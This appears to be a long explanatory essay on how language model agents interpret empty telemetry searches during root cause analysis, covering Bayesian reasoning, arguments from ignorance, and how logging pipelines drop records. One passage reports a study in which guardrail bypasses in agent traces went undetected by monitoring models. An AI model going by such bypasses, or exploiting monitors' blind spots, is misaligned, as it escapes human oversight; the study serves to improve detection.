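# How language model agents reason from absence of evidence in operational telemetry

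## What an agent sees when it reads telemetry

Reasoning from absence of evidence means drawing a conclusion from not finding something. People who run software do this daily. For example, an engineer searches a service's error log, finds no errors, and rules out the service as the cause of a problem. Language model agents now make the same kind of inference. Whether a person or an agent searches the log, finding no errors is evidence against a failure only if the failure would have been logged.

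The agents search telemetry, the records that a running system emits about itself. OpenTelemetry maintains a widely used open standard for these records, and its introductory *Observability primer* explains that the application's own code must emit them. If no programmer wrote or installed that code, the system runs without emitting any records.

### Logs, metrics and traces

An online shop might consist of microservices, which are small services that call one another over a network. When a customer presses "Pay", a gateway passes the request to the checkout service, which calls a payment service.

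A log is a series of timestamped messages that a service writes as it runs. If the payment service is slow to answer, checkout might write this line:

`10:04:17 ERROR checkout: payment call timed out after 5 s`

Somebody had to decide beforehand that a timeout deserved a line, choose its wording and give it the level ERROR.

A metric is a number that summarizes activity over a period of time, such as `checkout requests, 10:04 to 10:05: 212`. It takes little storage and is easy to plot, but it doesn't show individual customers.

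A span is the timed record of one piece of work, and a trace is the set of spans that belong to one request. The press of "Pay" might leave this trace:

```
gateway       POST /pay      5.2 s
  checkout    place order    5.1 s
    payment   charge card    5.0 s   status: Error
```

Each span includes its trace's identifier and, unless it is the top span, its parent's identifier, so software can reassemble the request even when the spans come from different machines. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a span's status is Unset, Error or Ok. Unset is the default and means the operation finished without an error. A span not marked as Error therefore counts as a success, and a search for failed spans finds only failures that code has caught and marked.

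*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds events to these three. Events are notices about restarts, evictions and the like from Kubernetes, the system that starts programs and places them on machines.

Software called an exporter sends the service's records either to a collector, which gathers and forwards them, or straight to a store, which keeps them and answers queries. For example, Loki stores logs and Prometheus stores metrics. An agent might query for every ERROR-level line from checkout between 10:00 and 10:10. The store can return only matching rows from the records that reached it. If there are none, the empty table it returns doesn't include the reason.

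### The agent and its task

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a query, a surrounding program (the harness) runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes either another query or its answer. These tools are now ordinary commercial products. For example, Grafana, which makes monitoring software, hosts a server that lets outside agents query a customer's metrics and logs.

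The usual task is root cause analysis, which means finding the fault that set off an incident rather than its later symptoms. Faults spread from service to service, so the component with the most obvious symptoms is often not where the fault began. Bi and colleagues pooled 90 test cases from eight public datasets. In each case, the agent receives a flagged period, a normal period before it, a list of components and the telemetry from both periods, and must rank the components likely to be the cause. In the median case, guessing the cause is as hard as picking it at random from about 29 candidates. Each case contains between 37,000 and 5.6 million rows.

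One of their cases shows how such an investigation runs and how misleading a quiet service can be. A misconfiguration left the address of a shop's inventory service pointing at no running copy of it, so calls from the cart service failed. Inventory logged no errors of its own. The agent, which could run SQL (a standard database language) over the raw files, first listed the available tables, then counted failing calls by service and found that cart had the most. It searched the logs for error words and found 1,291 lines in which inventory had refused cart's connection. It then checked inventory's incoming requests, which had run at about 1,450 a minute, fell to 109 in the first half-minute of the fault, and then stopped. After some further checks of inventory's logs and position in the system, the agent named inventory as the source of the fault on its 31st query.

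Part of the decisive evidence was that expected requests never arrived. Other methods in the same study missed this evidence. One followed the chain of calls down from the first alert, comparing the calls that each service received. It stopped at cart because it had nothing to compare for a service that received no calls. Statistical methods that give high scores only to rising metrics ranked inventory's collapsing request count second to last among 373 columns.

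An agent rarely reads all of the telemetry and instead works from extracts. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) uses OpenRCA, a public set of incidents in which half an hour of telemetry comes to roughly 2 gigabytes, far more than a model can take in. A filter often selects the data before the model sees any of it. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) describes a metrics tool that returns only the series with statistically significant deviations. This is sensible because most series stay flat during an incident, but the model then can't tell a flat metric from one that nobody collected unless the tool also lists what it checked.

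People disagree about how much of the evidence a model should choose for itself. InfoQ's *AI Root Cause Analysis Shifts from Model Reasoning to Context Engineering* describes two camps, one that lets the agent fetch telemetry as it works and one that selects the evidence in advance and gives it to the model in a single call. Coroot, a monitoring company in the second camp, gave eleven models the same prepared evidence about one staged network fault. All three of the leading closed models named the cause, and the engineer who ran the test concluded that the reasoning part "is basically solved". One scenario with the answer already in the prompt is weak support for that conclusion, and it cannot show what happens when the pipeline leaves the answer out. Bi and colleagues tested both designs on the same cases. Averaged over three mid-tier models, the top-ranked suspect was correct in 65% of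 cases with prepared evidence and in 73% when the models could query freely with SQL. An agent that can query again can investigate an empty result, which a model limited to a single call cannot do.

### Traces of agents' own work

Agents also emit telemetry of their own. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a standard still in development, defines a span named `invoke_agent` for a call to an agent and one named `execute_tool` for the use of a tool, with fields for the model, the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and any error. The fields for the agent's instructions and the messages it received are opt-in, so their absence from a trace is not evidence that the agent ran without instructions.

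A second model can then read the trace and look for errors. *TRAIL* (2025) was an early test of this, with 148 traces containing 1,987 spans, 575 of which have at least one error. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reuses those traces and counts 841 individual errors.

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications. The faults included failed tools, late replies and tasks sent to the wrong agent. The strongest model they tested identified the type of fault from a single trace in only 24.8% of cases. Models did especially badly when a guardrail, a check that should block forbidden requests, was bypassed. The trace then contains an ordinary entry marked "pass" and no error, so a reader can spot the fault only by knowing that the check should have refused the request.

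The telemetry of a shop and the telemetry of an agent thus pose the same problem, and evidence from both bears on it.

### A search that returns zero rows

Suppose a few customers of the shop report that they could not pay. An engineer suspects that the checkout service failed between 10:00 and 10:10 and asks an agent to find out. The agent searches the service's logs for errors in those ten minutes and gets zero rows.

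There are six possible explanations, given here in the order in which a record would travel from the service to the agent's answer.

1. No fault occurred. Checkout worked throughout, and the customers' trouble lay elsewhere, perhaps with their own bank.

2. The fault wrote no record. Checkout froze before it reached the line of code that logs an error, or the customers' requests never got as far as checkout. The misconfigured inventory service was a case of this kind: its own error log would have stayed empty however long an agent searched it.

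3. The record was lost. Checkout wrote the error line, but the line never arrived in the store or did not stay there. A machine that crashes, for example, can take its unsent lines with it.

4. The query missed it. The line sits in the store, but the agent asked for `checkout` where the logs have `checkout-svc`, or gave the hour in the wrong time zone. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, found a neat example in a commercial service for looking people up. A search with the seniority `vp` returned 28,417 people. The same search with `vice_president` returned none, and the service reported success both times.

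5. Access was refused. The agent's account may not read checkout's logs. Grafana's *MCP tools reference* lists a required permission beside each tool, and some of these permissions apply to one data source at a time, so an agent can be free to read the metrics and barred from the logs. A refusal that arrives as an error message is easy to recognise. If some program along the way turns it into an empty list, the agent sees zero rows.

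6. The agent overlooked it. Evidence of the failure lies within reach, in a result the agent has already fetched or in a table it never opened. The payment service's log, say, may be full of calls from checkout that broke off halfway. Gopal and Krishnan report that the OpenRCA agent often left available files unread and tended to settle on the first anomaly it found.

Only the first of these explanations rules out a fault in checkout. The others leave the question open or hide a fault, and each requires a different next step. If the query used the wrong name, the agent needs to correct it. If a record was lost, the agent needs to check a neighbouring service's log. If access was refused, it needs to ask a human who has the right to grant it. More than one explanation can hold at once, so an agent that corrects its query and still gets zero rows may be reading a log with missing records.

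Faults that leave no findable evidence seem too common to ignore. Bi and colleagues screened 542 published cases, each with a labelled fault, to build their test set. They discarded 56, about one in ten, because neither a model acting as judge nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault in the telemetry. Some of those labels may be wrong, and chaos experiments are a poor guide to how often real systems fail without leaving evidence. Still, the cases came from datasets published for diagnosis, which should contain evidence of their faults.

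### Why both errors matter

If the agent takes zero rows to mean that checkout is healthy when it is failing, the engineer gets a false all-clear. Customers remain unable to pay while the engineer examines the payment service. The error also tends to persist, since people seldom go back to a component they have ruled out.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, examined 154 failed investigations by one agent design running on two models. The agent had read silence, a flat line or missing data as a sign of health in 30% of the failures with one model and 44% with the other. These percentages cover only failed runs, which often included other mistakes, so they do not measure how often an empty result misleads an agent.

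When a search for checkout errors returns zero rows, the agent has good reason to look elsewhere, provided that checkout logs all its errors, the store received them, and the query was right. An agent forbidden to make this inference could only answer that the logs may be incomplete and that it cannot rule checkout out. That answer is true but nearly useless, because it applies equally to the gateway, the payment service and every other component that logged no error. Root cause analysis proceeds largely by elimination, and an engineer who has some 29 possible culprits and cannot eliminate any of them has made no progress. Refusing the inference when those conditions hold wastes the engineer's time and may prompt a restart of a service that was working.

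Tests of these agents tend to measure either unsupported answers or needless refusals, but not both. Each of the 90 cases that Bi and colleagues kept has a fault that left evidence, so an agent can score well without ever reporting that nothing went wrong. Zhang and colleagues included 25 runs with no fault among their 275. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) includes pairs of traces that look identical to the model but have different causes. It counts unsupported answers on those pairs separately from needless refusals on traces that contain enough evidence to identify the cause.

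## When silence counts as evidence

If a checkout failure would certainly have left an error line, a search for error lines that returns zero rows shows that checkout did not fail. Often a failure would only probably have left one, and a short formula from probability theory then shows how strongly the empty result counts as evidence against a failure.

### The odds formula

Let H be the hypothesis that a fault occurred in checkout, and let S be silence, meaning the search returned zero rows. The prior, P(H), is the probability of a fault before the search. The posterior, P(H|S), is the probability of a fault given the silence. P(S|H) is the probability of silence if there was a fault, and P(S|not H) is the probability of silence if there was none.

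Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after an observation, gives

```
P(H|S)      =  P(S|H)     × P(H)      / P(S)
P(not H|S)  =  P(S|not H) × P(not H)  / P(S)
```

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(S):

```
  P(H|S)          P(H)          P(S|H)
----------   =  --------   ×  ----------
P(not H|S)      P(not H)      P(S|not H)
```

The left side is the odds of a fault after the search, the next term is the odds before it, and the last fraction is the likelihood ratio. (A 20% chance is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25.) Silence counts against a fault only if this ratio is below 1, meaning that silence is less likely when there is a fault than when the system is healthy. If the ratio is 1, silence leaves the odds unchanged, and if it is above 1, silence makes a fault more likely.

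Suppose that, given the customers' complaints, there is a 20% chance that checkout failed, and that a healthy checkout never logs an error, so P(S|not H) is 1. The only other number needed is the detection probability, which is the chance that a fault would have appeared in the records the agent read if it had happened. P(S|H) is 1 minus the detection probability.

With a detection probability of 0.9, an empty result lowers the odds of a fault from 0.25 to 0.025, a probability of about 2.4%. Counting cases gives the same answer. In 1,000 situations like this one, checkout fails in 200 and leaves error lines in 180 of them. The agent gets zero rows in the other 20 and in the 800 where checkout is healthy, so checkout has failed in 20 of the 820 cases with no rows. The agent sees the same empty table when the detection probability is lower, but a fault is more likely. At 0.3, 140 of the 200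 failures leave no error lines, so checkout has failed in 140 of the 940 cases with no rows, or 14.9%. At 0, the probability of a fault stays at 20%.

The chance of a fault after a silent search also depends on the prior. The table shows this chance for three priors, still assuming no false error records.

| Detection probability | Prior of 5% | Prior of 20% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
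| 0.3 | 3.6% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

A search good enough to rule out an unlikely cause can therefore be too weak to rule out the most likely one. If a trace already points to checkout and the prior probability that it failed is 50%, a search that detects such failures 90% of the time and finds nothing still leaves about a 9% chance that checkout failed.

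Detection probability depends on the whole path from the fault to the agent's answer, not just on the logging code. The fault must leave a record that survives sampling (keeping only a share of the records) and crashes, that the query matches, that the agent is allowed to read and that the agent notices. The detection probability is the product of the chances of these five steps, each calculated assuming the earlier steps succeeded. If each chance is 0.95, the product is only 0.77, and silence leaves the engineer with a 5.4% chance of a fault, compared with 1.2% if the detection probability were 0.95. If any of the five chances is zero, so is the product. For example, an agent that searches for `checkout` when the logs use `checkout-svc` learns nothing from the silence, however carefully the programmers wrote the error handling.

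Few measurements cover the whole path. Bi and colleagues found no evidence of the fault in about one in ten of the published cases they screened. If those cases were labelled correctly, the average detection probability was about 0.9 even for a reader with access to all the data. That figure is a rough ceiling, and a single search of one log will usually fall below it.

Further searching adds evidence only if a later search could find a fault that the earlier one missed. Suppose the probability of a fault is 20%, and two sources each detect 30% of faults and miss them independently. If both find nothing, the probability falls to 10.9%. Running the same misspelled query ten times leaves it at 20%.

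### Why an empty search must count for something

The popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" contradicts the rules of probability if taken literally, but it is a useful warning to anyone who has hardly looked. People often credit it to the astronomers Carl Sagan or Martin Rees, though a version was in print by 1888.

Let E be the event that the search finds an error line. The prior is then an average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each result is:

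```
P(H)  =  P(E) × P(H|E)  +  P(not E) × P(H|not E)
```

The prior probability of a fault is the average of its probabilities after each possible search result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if finding an error line would raise the probability of a fault, failing to find one must lower it, as long as both results are possible. In the case with a detection probability of 0.3, the search finds an error line 6% of the time, and a fault is then certain. The other 94% of the time, the probability of a fault drops to 14.9%. The weighted average of these two probabilities is 20%, which is the prior.

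Finding no error line may lower the probability of a fault only slightly. Suppose one checkout fault in a hundred leaves an error line, and nothing else does. Finding a line then raises the probability of a fault from 20% to 100%, while finding none lowers it from 20% to 19.8%. An engineer can ignore a change that small, but an agent that treats an error line as evidence of a fault must, to be consistent, treat its absence as some evidence against one.

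In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) tested the slogan in much this way, using the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. This ratio is the last fraction of the odds formula, used without the prior. In Sober's main example, a fossil midway in form between two living species is evidence that they share an ancestor. A failed search for such a fossil must then be evidence against a shared ancestor, but only weak evidence, because few animals fossilise and expeditions find few of the fossils. Sober therefore proposed reading the slogan charitably, to mean that absence of evidence is usually not much evidence of absence.

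One practical reason to leave out the prior is that the engineer may have relevant information, such as that someone changed checkout's code at 09:55. The agent could report that zero rows were ten times as likely if checkout was healthy as if it had failed, and let the engineer supply the prior.

Sober also discussed selection effects, which arise when the way people collect data affects which cases they see. The standard example is the physicist Arthur Eddington's fishing net. Its holes are ten inches wide, so it catches only fish longer than that. A catch without small fish is equally likely whether or not the lake contains them, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their absence from the catch is no evidence that the lake has none. Tracing software can have the same effect. It commonly sends a span only when the operation ends, so a request that hangs forever never appears among the finished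 spans. An agent that searches those spans for such requests will find none, whether or not any exist.

### Silence as a sign of trouble

The calculation assumed that a healthy service does not write the error lines in these examples. When records that a healthy service does write are missing, their absence is evidence of a fault.

Suppose the checkout service should report every minute while it is running, and its 10:04 report is missing. A fault stops the report 95% of the time, and a healthy service's report is lost 5% of the time. If 200 of 1,000 situations involve a fault, the report is missing in 190 of those and in 40 of the 800 healthy cases. The missing report therefore raises the probability of a fault from 20% to 190/230, or about 83%. In terms of odds, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19, which raises the odds of a fault from 0.25 to 4.75.

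This result is sensitive to how reliably a healthy service reports. If 20% of its reports are lost, 160 silences come from a healthy service and 190 from a faulty one, so the probability that a silence indicates a fault is only 54%.

An empty error log can also be evidence of a fault. Many services write a few harmless errors throughout the day. Suppose that a healthy checkout writes at least one in 95% of ten-minute periods, and that the suspected fault is a freeze, which stops all logging 95% of the time. These are the same numbers as in the missing report example, so an empty error log gives an 83% chance that checkout froze. An agent that takes the empty log as evidence that checkout is healthy has the inference backwards. To avoid this mistake, it needs to check how many errors the log holds on an ordinary morning. It also needs a more specific hypothesis than "a fault", since timeouts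 add error lines and freezes stop them.

When a search of a computer system's logs fails to finish, the failure can be evidence of the fault under investigation, because the fault can also stop the search. If checkout and the log store share an overloaded network, a query is more likely to time out during a fault than at other times. The timeout is then some evidence that a fault occurred, and no evidence that checkout was healthy. Fossil expeditions are different. In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a commentary on Sober's paper, Strevens (2008) discusses an expedition that has not yet returned and one whose truck broke down on the way. He considers it uncontroversial that their silence is no evidence of absence. This is right for fossils, because extinct animals can't affect whether an expedition finishes.

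### The argument from ignorance

Logic textbooks have long treated inference from a lack of evidence as a fallacy, called the argument from ignorance. A stock example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares this with an argument that many people would accept: "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects". If researchers tested the drug properly, they would probably have found side effects if it were dangerous, so finding none is evidence that it is safe. Nobody has a test that would reveal ghosts or rule them out, so the lack of a disproof is about as likely whether or not they exist.

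*Arguments from Ignorance* (Walton, 1996) defends the argument from ignorance as a common and legitimate kind of reasoning. *On Arguments from Ignorance* (Hinton, 2018) quotes the main premise of its basic form from a later book by Walton and colleagues: "If A were true, then A would be known to be true." If A is not known to be true, it follows that A is false. In one of Walton's examples, a passenger can infer that the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle does not stop at Hatfield, because the timetable lists every stop and Hatfield is not on it. Databases that count every unrecorded fact as false apply the same rule. As a counterexample, Walton notes that nobody can infer from Aristotle's surviving works that he never discussed a subject, because some of his works are lost.

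Walton's main premise sets the detection probability in the odds formula to 1. In Hinton's weaker version, a person may reject a claim when no reliable evidence for it is available and it is reasonable to expect that such evidence would be available if the claim were true. Someone who doubts the agent's conclusion about checkout can therefore argue either that the evidence exists and the agent missed it, or that nobody should have expected evidence because this kind of fault leaves no record or destroys it. The agent can often answer the first objection by fixing its search. To answer the second, it needs to know how checkout logs its failures, which it can't learn by searching for error lines.

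Hinton also denies that reading a complete list is an argument from ignorance. Someone who sees that Poland is not on the full list of football World Cup winners is not ignorant of anything relevant. Hinton distinguishes between not knowing whether an item is in the data and knowing that it is not. The same distinction applies to telemetry. After a correct and successful query, the agent knows that the store holds no matching error line. If the query failed without the agent noticing, the agent doesn't know whether the store holds one. Even after a successful query, the agent still has to infer what happened in checkout, because the result only shows what is in the store.

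Walton included cases of precaution that Hinton would exclude. For example, someone at a firing range who does not know that a gun is unloaded should treat it as loaded. Hinton objects that this is a rule of caution, not a reason to believe that the gun is loaded. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues for a broader view, on which some arguments from ignorance are sound even though the truth would not necessarily have come to light. On either view, an investigator needs to treat beliefs and precautions separately. An agent that finds no record of a backup should not delete the database, but it also should not report that there is no backup unless the missing record supports that conclusion.

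In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004), the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn asked how strong such arguments are instead of searching for a valid form. They held that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. The later paper by Hahn and colleagues develops this idea using terms from medical testing. Sensitivity, the detection probability, is the chance that a test finds what is there. Selectivity, P(S|not H), is the chance that it finds nothing when nothing is there. These two numbers and the prior determine how far to trust a positive or negative result.

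A positive result usually deserves more trust than a negative one, because most tests miss things more often than they raise false alarms, but a low prior can reverse this. Take a log search with a sensitivity and a selectivity of 0.9 each, and keep the prior of 20%. Of 1,000 searches, 260 find an error line, and 180 of those (69%) come from a real fault. The other 740 find nothing, and checkout was healthy in 720 of them (97%). The engineer should therefore be more confident that checkout is healthy after silence than that it has a fault after an error. Both results change the odds by a factor of nine, so the difference comes entirely from the prior, which already gave checkout an 80% chance of being healthy.

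Hahn and colleagues also treat completeness as a matter of degree. In their example, the organizer of a staff picnic is asked whether Smith is coming and replies that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". If nobody has answered the invitation yet, this means very little. If everybody has answered, Smith is coming. In between, confidence that he is coming should rise with the share of colleagues who have replied. Similarly, an agent that searches the logs of checkout and finds nothing should be less confident if it has logs from only eight of the twelve running copies than if it has all of them.

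People seem to reason roughly this way. In an earlier experiment by Oaksford and Hahn, participants found a negative argument stronger when it rested on fifty studies than when it rested on one. Hahn and colleagues then asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate, from 0 to 10, how convinced a character in a dialogue should be. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. The reliability of the source made a far larger difference, with averages of 5.58 for reliable sources and 3.21 for unreliable ones.

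A second experiment, with 72 undergraduates, came closer to varying the detection probability. It used arguments based on a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable, and the strength of negative evidence differed from one source to another. For the library, the inference that a book is on the shelf because the catalogue does not list it as absent scored 6.16, while the inference that it is not on the shelf because the catalogue does not list it as present scored 4.0. An agent makes the first kind of inference when it concludes that checkout works because no record shows it failing, and the second kind when it concludes that checkout is down because no record shows it running. Which inference is stronger depends on whether the system records failures or normal operation more dependably.

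These ratings are evidence about what people find convincing. The case for Bayes' theorem as the right standard rests on the mathematics, not on the ratings, and the ratings do not measure how well a language model would apply the theorem.

### "I would have heard by now"

Most people can't check for themselves whether something has happened, so they depend on others to tell them. In *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011), the philosopher Sanford Goldberg describes how this lets them treat hearing nothing as evidence that it hasn't happened. A New Yorker who has read nothing about the Yankees moving their stadium to Connecticut can be confident that they haven't moved it. This confidence depends on what Goldberg calls coverage, meaning that reporters follow the team and would have found out and published the story.

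In an Illinois Times column, the writer recalls telling a friend that extreme poverty in the world had fallen a great deal over two decades. The friend wrongly denied it, reasoning that it would have been in the news. The columnist accepts that a sports fan can reasonably infer from a lack of news that the team has not yet traded its star. Such a trade is sudden and reporters are waiting for it, whereas the decline in poverty was slow, happened mostly far from newsrooms, and drew little coverage.

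Monitoring tends to catch sudden faults better than gradual ones. An alert that fires when errors double within five minutes is good at detecting a crash but can miss a service that leaks a little memory every hour. An agent that infers from the lack of alerts that the service is healthy can therefore overlook the leak. The probability of detection depends on both the type of fault and the type of record, so no single figure applies to all monitoring.

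Reliable coverage also requires that information has had time to arrive and that the reader can receive it. A fan who has spent a week on a mountain without news can infer nothing about the trade from not having heard of it. If a store receives its records five minutes late, an agent that searches it for errors at 10:10 has no coverage of the last five minutes. The same search of that period at 10:20 could have a detection probability of 0.9.

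### When nobody knows the detection probability

The numbers in the checkout example are made up. In a real incident the agent has to guess checkout's detection probability, and this is the most serious difficulty for the Bayesian account. An agent that assumes 0.9 when the true value is 0.3 will report a 2.4% chance of a fault when it should report 14.9%, and readers can mistake such a precise figure for a measurement.

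Strevens tries to explain why statisticians like the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" by reading it as a claim that absence of evidence is not objective evidence. Evidence is objective, in this sense, to the extent that people agree on the relevant probabilities. The chance of missing a fossil of an extinct animal depends on where it lived, what ate it, how its bones might have been preserved and where the expedition dug, and scientists will estimate all of these differently. They can agree that a failed search counts against the animal's existence, but not on how much. Strevens writes that without agreement on the degree, "agreement on the direction of confirmation is worthless", because nobody can tell whether the animal never existed or the search was too short.

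An agent needs to know the detection probability to interpret a search that finds nothing, but not one that finds something only a fault could produce. If a healthy checkout never logs errors, one error line proves there is a fault, however unlikely the search was to find it. In the same way, one fossil proves that an animal existed, because an animal that never existed leaves no fossils.

A Bayesian can reply that the agent should average over its doubt about the detection probability. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that it has the right service name, which would let it detect 90% of faults, and 20% sure that it has the wrong one, which would let it detect none. The detection probability is then 0.72, and the posterior is 6.5%, compared with 2.4% for an agent with no such doubt. This is better than ignoring the doubt, but it hardly answers Strevens, who points out that such weights, like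 the 80% here, are as subjective as the number they replace.

Many decisions don't require an exact detection probability. Suppose the engineer will stop investigating checkout once the chance of a fault is below 5%. With a prior of 20%, silence is enough if the detection probability is about 0.79 or more. If the engineer can show that it is at least 0.8, the chance of a fault is at most 4.8%, and colleagues who disagree about whether the true figure is 0.85 or 0.95 will still make the same decision.

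Wide bounds can be enough to answer some questions but not others. If the detection probability could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9, the chance of a checkout fault is between 2.4% and 14.9%. The upper end is too high to rule out checkout. But if payment has a 40% chance of being at fault, the engineer should examine payment first, whatever the exact detection probability. Similarly, in the case of the missing minute-by-minute report, a fault is more likely than not whether a healthy service loses 5% or 20% of its reports.

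These bounds assume a prior of 20%, which is also open to dispute. With a prior of 50%, getting the posterior below 5% takes a detection probability of about 0.95. An agent will therefore probably need unusually good records to rule out a leading suspect on silence alone.

Telemetry has an advantage over fossils here, because people built the recording system and can examine it. They can check that the code that handles a timeout writes an error line, and they can look at past incidents. If each of the last thirty checkout failures left an error line, the detection probability is probably at least 0.9, since a lower value would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Strevens also concedes that a fruitless search can be objective evidence when it has covered the whole search space. An agent can often search an entire log, unlike a fossil hunter, who can't dig up the whole earth.

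However, past incidents can mislead in the same way as Eddington's net. If the team learned of those thirty failures from the error log, all thirty were bound to have an error line, and the perfect record is no evidence about failures that left none. A fair count would use failures found in some other way, such as through customer complaints. Even that count would cover only the kinds of fault that have happened before, so for a new kind the engineer is not much better placed than the fossil hunter.

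In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer uses the study of the earth's distant past to criticize the probabilistic view, which Brewer takes to be that absence of evidence counts when finding evidence was highly expected. Geologists who study that past rarely expect to find evidence, yet they routinely argue from its absence. This objection does little damage to the odds formula itself, which gives a little weight even to an empty search that was unlikely to find anything. But Brewer's alternative is a sensible guide to the cases that bounds cannot settle. Brewer holds that appealing to missing evidence is worthwhile because it gives researchers a framework for investigating the assumptions around the hypothesis. For an agent with zero rows and no idea of the detection probability, those assumptions are that checkout logs its timeouts, that its lines were reaching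 the store at 10:04, and that the service goes by the name in the query. The agent can check the last assumption in seconds by searching for any line from checkout, not just errors.

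## How events go missing from logs, metrics and traces

An error line from a checkout service passes through several programs before an agent can find it, and any of them can drop it. The makers of these programs publish the default settings, so an engineer can often work out which failures would have left a record.

### From the fault to the store

Some failures go unrecorded because nobody wrote a log statement for that part of the code or because somebody turned recording off. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variable Specification* lists a setting, `OTEL_SDK_DISABLED`, that replaces the recording code with a version that does nothing.

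Filtering by log level also removes events. Every line has a level, such as DEBUG, WARNING or ERROR, and an administrator can discard the less serious lines to save space. On many Linux machines, the lines go first to journald, systemd's logging service, which stores every level by default according to the *journald.conf* manual page. If someone has raised the threshold to errors only, and the checkout service logs a timeout as a warning because it will retry, the journal will have no record of the timeout.

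Traces may also be sampled. OpenTelemetry's libraries keep every trace by default, but a busy system may keep only 1% of them. Each service follows its caller's sampling decision by default, so if the gateway doesn't keep a request's trace, the checkout and payment services send no spans for it, whatever happens to the request later.

Rate limits discard records when a service writes too many, which often happens during a fault. By default, journald accepts 10,000 lines per service every 30 seconds, and it raises this allowance up to sixfold if the disk has room. Suppose the allowance is 50,000 lines and a checkout service stuck in a retry loop writes 5,000 lines a second. The service reaches the limit in ten seconds, and journald drops everything it writes in the other twenty, recording only the number of lines dropped. A line that explains the fault and is written at a random moment in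 those 30 seconds has a one in three chance of being recorded.

Loki, the log store, limits which lines it accepts. A sender can retry lines that Loki rejected for arriving too fast. But Grafana Labs' *Enforce rate limits and push request validation* explains that Loki by default permanently discards any line over the maximum length. Such a line could easily be an error message that includes the whole failed request. Operators can also block a customer's data, and one setting makes Loki drop the blocked lines without returning an error to the sender.

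Records wait in memory queues on their way to storage. OpenTelemetry's library for the Go programming language adds each span to a queue of up to 2,048 when the operation ends, and sends a batch at least every five seconds. If the receiver stops responding, a service that finishes 200 spans a second fills the queue in about ten seconds. The library cancels a stalled export only after thirty seconds, so it drops about twenty seconds of spans. Programmers can make the service wait for space instead, but then a monitoring problem can slow down customer requests, such as payments.

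The collector also has a queue. OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency* gives a typical size of 1,000 batches and a default limit of five minutes for retrying a failed delivery. During a network outage, the collector drops new records if the queue fills first, and the oldest records if the retry limit comes first. An eight-minute outage in light traffic may therefore lose roughly the first three minutes of records, while a four-minute outage in heavy traffic may lose everything after the first minute. An agent that finds records from one part of an outage can't assume that the rest arrived.

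A crash destroys whatever is still waiting in memory. The default settings limit how much that normally is:

| Records | Where they wait | Usual longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Logs sent through OpenTelemetry | Memory of the service | 1 second |
| Spans | Memory of the service | 5 seconds after the span ends |
| Metrics sent through OpenTelemetry | Memory of the service | 60 seconds |
| journald lines at level ERR or less serious | Memory of the machine | 5 minutes |

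journald runs as a separate program, so if only checkout crashes, journald still has the lines it received. If the whole machine loses power, up to five minutes of error lines can disappear. journald writes to disk immediately when it receives a line at the more serious level CRIT, so a programmer's choice between ERR and CRIT can determine whether the last message survives.

Prometheus usually collects metrics by scraping, which means requesting the current numbers from each copy of a service at regular intervals. If checkout is too overloaded to answer, all its own metrics have a gap at that point, although Prometheus' *Jobs and instances* describes a separate series that records the failed scrape. A scrape can also fail because a bug produces too much data. If an operator has limited the number of values per scrape and checkout exceeds that limit by creating a new metric series for every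 customer, Prometheus rejects the entire scrape, including the ordinary error count.

Records can also arrive too late. Loki groups log lines that share one set of labels into a stream. With the settings that Grafana Labs' *The concise guide to Loki* recommends, it rejects any line more than an hour older than the newest line in its stream. Suppose the twelve copies of checkout share a stream, and one copy loses its connection for ninety minutes but saves its lines on disk. By the time it reconnects and sends them, the other eleven copies have added newer lines, so Loki rejects the first half-hour of the backlog, which covers the start of the trouble.

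Finally, stores delete old records. Prometheus' *Storage* gives a default retention period of 15 days. journald instead limits the disk space it uses, by default to 10% of the file system and at most 4 gigabytes, and deletes old files to stay within the limit. A fault that floods the journal with errors can therefore cause journald to delete records from the hours before it, when the cause may have appeared. An agent that looks for the first occurrence of an error will find only the earliest one still stored.

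### Three kinds of missing data

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that made data go missing. Before then, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), analysts usually assumed that the loss was entirely random. Statisticians now distinguish three mechanisms of data loss.

Let Y be the complete data, meaning everything that a perfect recording system would hold. Y_obs is the part that the store has and Y_mis is the part that it lacks. R is a set of marks, one for each value in Y, showing whether the store has that value. The mechanisms differ in what the probability of R depends on:

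```
Missing completely at random:   P(R|Y) = P(R)
Missing at random:              P(R|Y) = P(R|Y_obs)
Missing not at random:          P(R|Y) depends on Y_mis, even given Y_obs
```

Uniform sampling makes traces go missing completely at random. If the gateway keeps 1% of requests, chosen without regard to their content, failed and successful requests are equally likely to reach the store. On average, the sample has the same proportion of failures as the full set of traces.

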